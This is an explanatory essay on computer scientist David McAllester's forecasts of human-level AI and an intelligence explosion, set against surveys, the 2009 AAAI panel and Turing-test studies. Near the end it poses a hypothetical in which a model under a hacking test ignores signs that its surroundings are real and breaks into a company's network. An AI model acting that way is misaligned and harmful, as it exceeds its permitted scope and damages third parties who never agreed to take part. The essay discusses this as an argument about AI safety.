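# David McAllester on when human-level AI will arrive and how fast it could surpass us

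## Who McAllester is and what the singularity debate was about

David McAllester, born in 1956, is an American computer scientist who has worked on automated reasoning, game playing and the theory of machine learning. Since 2009 he has said publicly that computers will one day build better versions of themselves and surpass human ability. He has made only a few statements about when and how fast this will happen, in remarks to journalists, blog posts, papers and lectures. He made the earliest of them when most AI researchers thought the prospect was remote.

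### His career

McAllester earned three degrees at MIT, the last of them a doctorate in 1987. He taught at Cornell for a year, returned to MIT until 1995, and then worked at AT&T Labs. In 2002 he joined the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a new computer science institute whose founding donor was Toyota Motor Corporation, and he was its chief academic officer until 2017. According to TTIC's *Faculty Highlight* about him, he retired in September 2025 and turned to a start-up, Platonics, which plans to build a competitor to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

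The timeline of research areas on McAllester's own page, *David McAllester*, has eighteen entries. One is planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. His 1991 paper with David Rosenblitt, which became one of the most influential in that field, described a planner that leaves the order of steps open for as long as it can and never examines the same partial plan twice. Another is computer chess, in which a program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and has to decide which lines to follow furthest. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, credited McAllester with first suggesting that a program track search depth separately for White and Black.

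McAllester rates his work on PAC-Bayesian bounds highest. These bounds limit how much worse a learned rule can do on new cases than on the cases it was learned from, and they loosen as the learner moves further from its starting assumptions. Around 2010 his group had one of the world's leading computer vision systems, which recognised objects by their movable parts. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, overtook it within a few years.

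That breadth is a fair reason to listen to him. A human-level AI would be one machine that can plan, prove theorems, see and talk. McAllester had tried to make machines do each of these, so he knew first-hand how hard they were.

Technical skill is different from forecasting skill. A theorist can often find out within weeks whether a proof holds, while someone who forecasts an event fifty years away gets almost no chance to learn from mistakes. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. In the same article, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. ChatGPT came out seven years later. Experts have also expected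 advances too soon. The statistician I. J. Good, whose argument started the singularity debate, expected a machine far cleverer than any human by 2000.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. It has no agreed test. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes a common feeling that AGI would need roughly human performance on most capabilities, but also that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. Two people can therefore predict different dates for AGI only because they define it differently.

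The word "singularity" has several meanings, which the philosopher David Chalmers sorted out in *The Singularity* (2010). Loosely, it means technological change so rapid that nobody can foresee its consequences. In the strictest sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the core sense, which lies between these, each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one until machines far surpass humans. McAllester's use is close to the core sense. He means the event in which computers come to out-think humans by building better versions of themselves.

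Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for the rapid chain of improvement that would follow once a machine could design better machines. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good's argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), takes up only a few lines. Laid out in steps, it runs:

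1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design a better machine than people can.
4. The better machine can design a better one still, and so on.
5. Intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

As Ord points out, Good left the fourth step implicit. The first four steps don't establish the conclusion, though Good thought it followed "unquestionably". They give a sequence of better and better machines, but such a sequence can slow down or stop short of anything remarkable.

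Chalmers located the gap in what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He described a chain in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however long the chain runs. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

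In its simplest form, then, the extra premise is that each improvement makes the next one no harder to find. Economists have a more exact version, which Ord sets out. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that goes into AI research. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is C times A, and A grows at the proportional rate

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

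Here δ is a constant that measures each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With C fixed, the last exponent determines how the growth rate changes. If λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If β is larger, every gain lowers it and the explosion dies out.

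So the simple premise is stronger than Good's argument requires. Ideas can get harder to find, as long as the machine workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, and the condition for acceleration is that r exceeds 1.

Whether it does has to be measured, and there is little data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Something else might well get in the way, because research needs both thought and computers to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how the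 process could stall if more of one cannot replace the other, since the extra machine researchers would be waiting for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that the share of research tasks only humans can do has to shrink quickly enough, or the remaining humans will limit the pace.

### Three questions that forecasts run together

A single date for "the singularity" combines the answers to three separate questions: when human-level AI will arrive, whether self-improvement will follow, and how fast it will go. Someone could expect AGI within ten years but no intelligence explosion after it, because they think good ideas are running out, while someone else could expect AGI to take a century and the explosion to follow within days.

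Good barely separated the arrival of human-level AI from what came after. He thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. Chalmers was more careful, allowing centuries for human-level AI to arrive and then decades for each later step, though he granted that years might be a reasonable guess for those steps. He also noted that the later steps could begin before human-level AI arrived, if a system well below human level overall happened to be good enough at improving itself.

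Even if an AI system can improve itself, its progress may not accelerate. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that gains over a few generations of current systems do not imply that later generations will improve faster.

The speed of a takeoff also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and by the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. If each round has some minimum length, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity in finite time, no matter how large the gain per round. A long training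 run can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At three months a round, eight rounds fit into two years. There are shortcuts, such as repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how much time they can save.

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about speed separately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that they asked how likely it was that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of "high-level machine intelligence". This term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. The answers to questions about an intelligence explosion stayed fairly stable from one survey to the next.

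### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

McAllester came into this debate through the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's most prominent professional body. Horvitz had known Good, and told The New Yorker that Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked". People outside the field were now treating one of those ideas as unquestionable truth. Horvitz wanted to know whether the field could do anything in advance about a bad outcome, even one that its members thought crazy or improbable.

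Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell co-chaired the panel, which had twenty-five members including them. After some months of email and telephone calls, panellists met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. Wallach and Allen (2009) remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the small field of machine ethics was there.

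The New Yorker later wrote that McAllester "headed the long-term panel". This is right if it refers to one of three focus groups, but he did not chair the whole panel. AAAI lists him as chair of the group on "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", and Wallach and Allen published the same list in July 2009. His group's subjects therefore included control, the pace of progress and the public's fears. Members presented highlights of the study that month at IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference. The six speakers included the chairs of the other two groups but not McAllester.

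The panel's leaders, Horvitz and Selman, gave only an interim general account of its conclusions, in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Under the heading of McAllester's group, they reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Panellists did agree that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged its likelihood. But the mood was relaxed. The biologists of 1975 had met during a moratorium on their experiments, whereas Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI researchers openly found progress in their field somewhat disappointing. Selman later described the attitude to The New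 Yorker: "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

The panel was sceptical about an explosion, but its members disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. *Artificial intelligence update 28* (2009), a blog post about a New Scientist article on the panel, reports that their guesses ranged from 20 to 1,000 years.

McAllester clearly disagreed with the majority, but it is hard to say by how much, because Horvitz and Selman's summary gave no dates or probabilities. It also named no dissenters. In November 2009 a Pittsburgh newspaper reported that McAllester gave the singularity a 10 per cent chance within 25 years and a 90 per cent chance within 75. He and the sceptics may have differed little about the first 25 years, since many people would call a 10 per cent chance low. Over 75 years the gap is very wide, unless the sceptics were thinking only of the next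 few decades.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman described a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers. The main reason he gave was that machines had begun to see and hear, in large part because of deep learning. Deep learning trains a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units. A training program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up following. The core ideas dated from the 1980s but had lacked enough computing power and data. Selman conceded that researchers had not predicted the advance, and that many had moved away from neural networks before it came.

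Large language models followed. These deep networks pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Developers then train them further on people's judgments of their answers and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, on the models' own attempts at problems where a computer can check the result. The panellists at Asilomar had no comparable systems to consider. Two of them, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, co-wrote a paper with Chan and others in September 2026. The group concluded that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible and urged governments to start preparing for one.

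## Forecasts reported by others, 2009 to 2015

The earliest record of McAllester's own timeline is *The Singularity*, a blog post of 31 July 2009 by Lance Fortnow, who studies how much time and memory computations need. The New York Times had just run a front-page story about the AAAI panel. Fortnow wrote that the story read a bit like bad science fiction, but that he knew several of the panellists well and thought them reasonable. McAllester was one of them, and the two had talked about the singularity.

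McAllester said the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually, but he wouldn't commit to a date. Fortnow's post paraphrases him throughout, so "definitely" may be Fortnow's word.

### The two milestones

McAllester expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", the point at which people can easily converse with computers. "Operational" presumably means that a computer is judged by what it can do in conversation, whether or not it is aware of anything. The second was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself, and that version does the same.

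He added that computers would need to reach the second milestone before they could do everything humans can. Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people, which then designs better ones. In McAllester's account, a computer starts improving itself while it still falls short of people in some ways, and reaches human level as a result. If he was right, the chain reaction will start before AI reaches human level, so anyone who waits for human-level AI as the warning sign will be warned late.

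The first milestone arrived in late 2022, thirteen years after the talk with Fortnow, when ChatGPT made easy conversation with a computer an everyday experience. McAllester got the details slightly wrong. A general-purpose chatbot caught the public's attention first, and people played with it from the start. He had expected people to notice the change in automated help systems that actually helped, and computers to become fun to talk to later.

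The second milestone is harder to judge, because AI can do part of the work of building AI without starting a self-sustaining reaction. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still treated such a reaction as a future event.

### Fortnow's objection

Fortnow didn't believe any of it. He wrote that McAllester's arguments assume that humans are just fancy computers. He thought people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that machines can never have, so there would never be a singularity. "We are more than Turing machines," he concluded. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Given enough time and tape, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

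Many of his readers were surprised to hear this from a computer scientist. One compared him to nineteenth-century chemists who believed nobody could ever make organic compounds in a laboratory. Others asked in what way people are more than Turing machines, and whether anyone could define self-awareness precisely enough to ask if a computer could have it. Another pointed out that our only evidence of other people's self-awareness is how they behave, and that a machine could in principle behave the same way.

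A chain reaction needs a computer that is good at designing computers. That computer might not have to be self-aware, so a chain reaction might be possible even if Fortnow was right about self-awareness. His claim about reasoning is a stronger objection to McAllester's view, but only if designing AI depends on the kind of reasoning that machines supposedly lack.

One of the better objections in the comments came from a reader who tried to prove that a chain reaction is impossible. The reader argued that if machine A can build machine B, then A can also simulate B step by step, so A can already do whatever B can, and B is no more intelligent. The same reader then pointed out a flaw in this argument, which is that the simulation may be so slow that A would need centuries to do what B can do in a day. On this view, a chain reaction makes machines faster and more efficient without changing what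 they can compute in principle.

Another reader tried to defend Fortnow's conclusion by arguing that simulating a brain would take too much computation. The reader assumed that simulating n neurons for one time step takes about n⁴ operations. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so one step would take about 10⁴⁴ operations, and a supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to finish it. The reader was half joking and had no evidence for the fourth power. Even if it were correct, the argument would rule out only AI built by copying a brain neuron by neuron.

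Jan Van den Bussche asked whether people would ever understand themselves well enough to program a computer to think like them. That was a serious worry in 2009. Deep learning has since weakened it, because developers can train a network to hold a conversation without first working out how people do it.

### Ten per cent by 2034, ninety per cent by 2084

On 2 November 2009, the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review published an article by Mike Cronin about the dangers of smart robots. In it, McAllester gave the singularity a 10 per cent chance of happening within 25 years and a 90 per cent chance within 75.

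These figures come from an online encyclopedia's summary of the article, so they are third-hand. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted a passage from the article in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), but the passage doesn't include the percentages. In it, Cronin reports McAllester's belief that machines will inevitably design and build smarter versions of themselves. They could then become "infinitely intelligent", which would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Cronin quoted McAllester directly only for the last phrase, so "infinitely" may be the journalist's wording. Nothing in Fortnow's account suggests that McAllester meant it literally.

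The two periods end in 2034 and 2084. McAllester therefore put the chance of a singularity at 80 per cent in the fifty years between those dates, and at 10 per cent for after 2084 or never. If there is no singularity by 2034, the forecast implies an 89 per cent chance (0.8/0.9) of one in the following fifty years.

The forecast also assumes that the yearly chance of a singularity rises. If it stayed constant, the chance of getting through three 25-year periods without a singularity would be 0.9³, or about 0.73, leaving only a 27 per cent chance of one by 2084. To reach 90 per cent, the yearly chance has to average about 0.4 per cent until 2034 and about 4.3 per cent after that. A constant chance makes sense if a single lucky idea could come at any time, but a rising one makes more sense if several discoveries have to come first, since success is unlikely in any year while most of them are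 missing.

McAllester gave no median, the date by which he would have thought a singularity as likely as not. Any estimate of it depends on which curve is fitted to his two points. A lognormal curve is common for waiting times because it starts at zero and has a long right-hand tail. It puts the median at the geometric mean of the two periods, √(25 × 75), or about 43 years, which gives 2053. A symmetric bell curve puts it at 50 years, which gives 2059.

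The lognormal curve gives only a 3 or 4 per cent chance of a singularity by the middle of 2029, when Fortnow's "couple of decades" end. The two statements of 2009 are therefore consistent if "could happen" meant a small chance. The curve gives only about a 1.5 per cent chance of a singularity before December 2026, so the fact that none has happened yet is almost no evidence against the forecast.

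### How other experts answered

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected several earlier polls that show how unusual McAllester's forecast was. In 2006 the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference celebrating fifty years of AI research asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years and another 41 per cent said never. McAllester's figures imply a better than even chance of a singularity within fifty years. His forecast was much closer to those of the 21 people who answered a poll at a 2009 conference on AGI, a small gathering of enthusiasts, which put even odds on machines doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

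Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked for the years by which it would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The table gives the median answers beside McAllester's forecast.

| Forecast | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
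|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester, 2009 | singularity | 2034 | not given | 2084 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited AI authors | high-level machine intelligence | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

McAllester and the experts were forecasting different events, which could explain why his forecast looks slower. Someone who expects human-level AI some years before an explosion will give the explosion a later date. If McAllester still held the view he had given Fortnow, however, he thought that computers could match humans at everything only after a chain reaction had begun. His chance of full human-level AI by 2034 would then have been about 10 per cent at most. A straight line between the survey's points gives about 37 per cent by the same year for its somewhat easier standard. On this reading, he was much more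 cautious than the respondents about human-level AI.

Müller and Bostrom also asked survey respondents how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty.

Combining these answers with the dates in the table, again drawing straight lines between the points, gives about a 9 per cent chance of such machines by 2034. By 2084 the chance is between 60 and 80 per cent, depending on what is assumed about the period more than thirty years after human-level AI, which the survey didn't ask about. For the most-cited authors, who gave 5 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty, the chance is about 4 per cent by 2034 and 40 to 70 per cent by 2084. This is rough arithmetic on medians, and no respondent gave these numbers. Still, it suggests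 that McAllester's 10 per cent was unremarkable but his 90 per cent was high.

The most-cited authors are the better comparison for McAllester, though only 29 of them replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the largest group, 72 of the 170 respondents, came from a conference on AGI, and that this group was also the most likely to reply. Müller and Bostrom reported that 65 per cent of those invited from the conference replied, against 29 per cent of the most-cited authors. People who already believe in AGI therefore pull the overall medians towards earlier dates.

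Müller and Bostrom also noted that AI forecasts tend to be "in 25 years or so", regardless of when they are made. McAllester used the same horizon, but gave only a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within that time.

### The New Yorker remark

McAllester's next reported statement about timing appeared on 23 November 2015 in *The Doomsday Invention* (also titled *The Philosopher of Doomsday*), the New Yorker's profile of Nick Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). McAllester was uncomfortable with any claim to be "ninety-nine per cent certain" of fifty years of safety. "That feels like hubris to me," he said.

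The quotation comes from an interview, since Khatchadourian wrote "he told me". It appears in the middle of his account of the 2009 Asilomar meeting, so a reader could easily mistake it for something McAllester said there. The article doesn't date the interview, but if it took place in 2015, the fifty years run to 2065.

Just before the quotation, Khatchadourian lists the questions that made the panel sceptical: whether intelligence can keep growing and whether it has an upper limit, whether better software is enough or a machine also needs long experience of the world, and whether a program can rewrite itself thoroughly without breaking down. Nobody knew the answers, and McAllester argued that such ignorance can't justify near certainty that nothing will go wrong. The panel as a whole had been far less worried than he was.

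At most, McAllester's remark implies a risk above 1 per cent over fifty years, which could mean 2 per cent or 60. Because the remark is about safety, the risk depends on both how likely a singularity is and how likely it would be to do harm.

His 2009 figures are consistent with this remark. The lognormal curve gives a 73 per cent chance of a singularity by 2065. To put the overall danger below 1 per cent, he would have had to give a singularity less than a 1.4 per cent chance of going badly, but he had called it an incredibly dangerous scenario. He could have made the same remark in 2009, so it is no evidence that he had changed his mind.

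### Alexander's list

Six months before the New Yorker article, Alexander had published a list of prominent AI researchers who had made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". McAllester was second, after Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The list was a response to several articles claiming that only outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking worried about advanced AI, and that the people who built it did not. Those articles kept citing the same few researchers, among them Andrew Ng.

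The "and/or" matters in McAllester's case because his entry shows that he took the danger seriously but is weak evidence that he expected a singularity soon. The entry consists of the Tribune-Review passage, an extract from his blog and Fortnow's account. It does not mention that he had given a singularity only a 10 per cent chance by 2034. Others on the list made bolder forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected it by 2040, with machines surpassing people by 2050.

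The list refuted the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried. It doesn't show how common the worry was, because Alexander chose people who were worried. Ng and McAllester had both been at Asilomar, according to the caption to the group photograph on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, and a list drawn from either man's side would have looked impressive. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) summarised Alexander's post for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology. She repeated his criteria and his conclusion that the two sides disagreed less than people thought, but left out the individual entries.

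Alexander argued that believers and sceptics disagreed about when to start preparing rather than about when human-level AI would arrive. He noted that some of the people most concerned about the risk, including Bostrom, expected it later than the researchers in Bostrom's own survey did. McAllester fits this pattern fairly well. He gave a 90 per cent chance that 25 years would pass without a singularity, but still objected to telling people they were safe.

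## What he wrote on his blog

McAllester started a blog called Machine Thoughts in July 2013. Langford (2013) announced it on his own machine learning blog, in *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*. McAllester made his main statement about timing in a post on 10 August 2014 called "Friendly AI and the Servant Mission". "Friendly AI" means AI whose goals make it safe for people. The servant mission was the goal he suggested for such an AI, which is to fulfil one person's requests within the law.

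Alexander quoted part of the post in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. An online encyclopedia quotes an overlapping part, which includes a forecast, missing from Alexander's extract, about conversation. Together, the two extracts give this argument.

### The argument

McAllester began by writing that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He thought it more rational to accept that "no one can really predict when human level AI will be achieved". He wrote that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had told him that when people asked for a date, he said it was between five and five hundred years away. Given this uncertainty, McAllester thought it prudent to consider friendly AI.

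He thought it likely that within a decade AI agents would be capable of "compelling conversation" about everyday events, the kind people discuss over dinner when they aren't talking about work. He expected this to happen long before machines could program themselves and set off an intelligence explosion. In the meantime, he expected early forms of AGI to be safe. Researchers could give them the servant mission or some other goal and test how they behaved. He noted that Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had also promoted an experimental approach. During this early period, people would have time to think about the more dangerous eras to come.

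In 2014 McAllester kept the order of events he had given Fortnow in 2009, with easy conversation first and the AI chain reaction later. He added a date for conversation and argued that the interval between the two would be useful.

His early AGI talks like a person but can't yet work on improving itself, so he must have used "AGI" to mean something weaker than a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Such a machine could do AI research, so it could already work on improving itself.

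It is hard to tell how confident he was that this early AGI would be harmless. He wrote that it "will be safe", but a few lines later, "if there is a coming era of safe (not too intelligent) AGI". The only reason he gives for safety in either extract is the one in brackets, that the machines wouldn't be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

### Five to five hundred years

McCarthy had been giving this range since at least 1972. He repeated it in a draft article, *The far out future of AI* (1987), where he explained that researchers had not yet identified some of the major conceptual problems, and that money couldn't guarantee a solution until they had. On his view, it makes sense that the range stayed the same for fifteen years, because researchers who don't know what is missing can't tell how much of it they have found.

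McAllester gave percentages for a singularity five years before he wrote that nobody can predict human-level AI. The two statements conflict if he meant that nobody can do better than McCarthy's range, but not if he meant that nobody can name the year, since a forecast that spreads its probability over many decades doesn't name one either.

A rough calculation shows how much wider McCarthy's range is than McAllester's. It treats McCarthy's 5 and 500 years as the 10 and 90 per cent points, as 25 and 75 years were in McAllester's forecast, and fits a lognormal curve to each. McCarthy's median is then √(5 × 500), or 50 years, close to McAllester's 43. But McCarthy's curve gives a 35 per cent chance of a wait shorter than 25 years and a 41 per cent chance of one longer than 75, while McAllester gave each a 10 per cent chance. McCarthy was talking about human-level AI rather than a singularity,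 and he probably picked round numbers for effect, so the comparison shouldn't carry much weight.

McAllester may have become less sure between 2009 and 2014. More likely, he quoted McCarthy to answer colleagues who were certain that nothing would happen. Later in the same post he made a forecast about conversation and gave a date for it, so he can't have thought that all progress in AI was unpredictable.

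McCarthy's range also supports McAllester's case for starting work on safety early, because someone who accepts the range can't rule out human-level AI in five years, even if they think it will more likely take decades.

McCarthy and McAllester seem to have disagreed about what would come next. In his 1987 draft, McCarthy expected AI to stay at human level for only "a few weeks", because people would spend money on faster computers for it and it would soon be far ahead of them. That would leave no time for the tests McAllester had in mind. But McAllester's safe period begins earlier, with machines that can hold a conversation but are well short of human level in other ways. Both could be right if such machines are around for years before AI reaches human level and then passes it within weeks.

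### Dinner conversation by 2024

The decade covered by McAllester's forecast ended in August 2024, when ChatGPT had been available for almost two years. Its users could judge the forecast for themselves, but there is also experimental evidence. Two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego ran versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

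In the first experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people online and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group played the human partners. The other four were judges, and each judge had one five-minute conversation with a person, OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The researchers had instructed the two OpenAI models to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously.

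Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54 per cent of its games, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They took GPT-3.5 for a human in 50 per cent and ELIZA in 22 per cent. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges could spot a bad imitation. They recognised real people as human in only 67 per cent of games.

Jones and Bergen published these results in May 2024, three months before the decade was up. They had tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Earlier chatbots had a poor record. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ran from 1990 to 2020, and its judges never found that a program had passed. Chatbots had been failing that contest for more than two decades when McAllester made his forecast.

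The second experiment was harder for the machines, because judges could compare them directly with people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge chat with a person and a machine simultaneously on a split screen, then say which was the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people online, and analysed 1,023 games. If judges could not tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the person in half of its games.

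| Machine | Told to play a character? | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

GPT-4.5 came out after McAllester's deadline, but Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B just before it, in July 2024. That model's 56 per cent averages 65 per cent with online judges and 45 per cent with undergraduates. GPT-4o, which millions of people were already using for conversation, did no better than ELIZA when nobody told it to play a character.

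GPT-4o's result shows that the Turing test measures something different from what McAllester forecast. He expected compelling conversation, which a machine can provide without convincing anyone that it is human. A machine can also fool people with terse, sloppy replies, as these characters did. Judges in the first experiment most often based their verdicts on style, such as spelling and tone, and seldom on knowledge or reasoning, according to their own explanations.

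The subject matter was closer to his forecast. The judges' most common approach was small talk about daily life and personal details, which they used in 36 per cent of games in the first experiment and 61 per cent in the second. In 2024 the judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time, but in 2025 such questions were among the least effective.

The median game in the second experiment had eight messages and lasted about four minutes, much shorter than a dinner. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that such results cover only brief text chats with strangers, and suggests that machines would do worse as judges learned what to ask. The evidence for that is mixed. Among the online judges of 2025, the number of games they had played was related to accuracy, but among the undergraduates it wasn't, and knowing more about language models didn't reliably help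 either group.

Even with these limits, McAllester's forecast was right. He had called it only "likely", and it came true with time to spare.

### The gap before self-improvement

He didn't say how long "long before" was. He had earlier put the median date for a singularity in the 2050s, about thirty years after his deadline for conversation, and given it only a 10 per cent chance of coming by 2034. If he still held those estimates in 2014, he should have expected the gap to last at least ten years, and probably about thirty.

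By December 2026 the gap had lasted four years, counting from ChatGPT, without an intelligence explosion. His figures implied a gap of at least ten years, so it was too early to tell whether he was right.

AI could speed up AI research well before any machine could improve itself unaided. If AI does a share s of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before. When AI does half the research, the pace doubles, and it can't rise further while people still do the other half, however good the AI gets. At s = 0.9, the work goes ten times as fast, even though the AI still depends on people. Real research is messier than this formula.

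McAllester's chain reaction would also require each new model to speed up work on the next, so that the pace kept rising. Comparing the pace of research in two periods can show that progress has become faster, but not whether it sped up once or has begun a continuing rise.

In the extracts from his post, McAllester treated talking machines as something to test. He didn't mention that they might also help build their successors, which would contribute to ending the safe period.

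### Whether early AGI is safe

Whether McAllester was right that early AGI would be safe depends on what "safe" means. Suppose developers are testing how well a model can break into computers. They tell it that everything it sees is a simulation, but they have mistakenly connected it to the internet. The model ignores signs that its surroundings are real and breaks into a company's network.

A case like this would count against McAllester if "safe" means that early AGI won't harm anyone outside the laboratory, because the model could get into other people's computers while still a long way from an intelligence explosion. It would also cast doubt on his reason for expecting safety, which was that AI would be harmless while it was "not too intelligent". This model is skilled enough to break in but has too little judgment to realise that it should stop. A cleverer model might have noticed where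 it was, so limited intelligence can make a system more dangerous if it has one powerful skill.

People can also misuse an AI that has no dangerous aims of its own. McAllester later taught this risk in an autumn 2024 lecture. His slides, *AI Safety* (McAllester, 2024), list malicious use first among the catastrophic risks he took from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

The same case would fit his view better if "safe" means that people can make mistakes and recover from them. In 2014 he contrasted the early period with a later one in which machines would improve themselves beyond anyone's control. If the developers found out what the model had done, looked for the cause and published the results, the test bed would be working as he intended. The lesson would even apply to his own proposal for an AI that fulfils requests within the law. Such an AI has to know when its actions have real consequences,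 and telling it that it is in a simulation can undermine that.

The second reading is closer to what McAllester was arguing, but it doesn't make his sentence defensible. He said that early AGI would be safe, and therefore suitable for experiments. In the hypothetical case, the experiment itself creates the danger, and the company whose network the model enters hasn't agreed to take part. It would be easier to defend the more modest claim that mistakes with early AGI will be small enough to learn from.

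*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a post on an online forum, makes a similar argument without assuming that early systems are harmless. Its author expects several "fast and frantic" years in which people build a series of AGIs of different designs before any of them can improve itself exponentially. Researchers would use that time to work out how to make AI safe, but also how to make it strong enough to improve itself. McAllester's argument holds only if they work out safety first.

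### Why the length of the gap matters

Learning from early systems takes time because people have to release a system, notice what goes wrong, find the cause and build the correction into the next one. If each round takes a year, a gap of thirty years allows thirty rounds and a gap of four years allows four. Some problems also take longer than a year to show up, or need new laws, and faster computers do little to speed up lawmaking.

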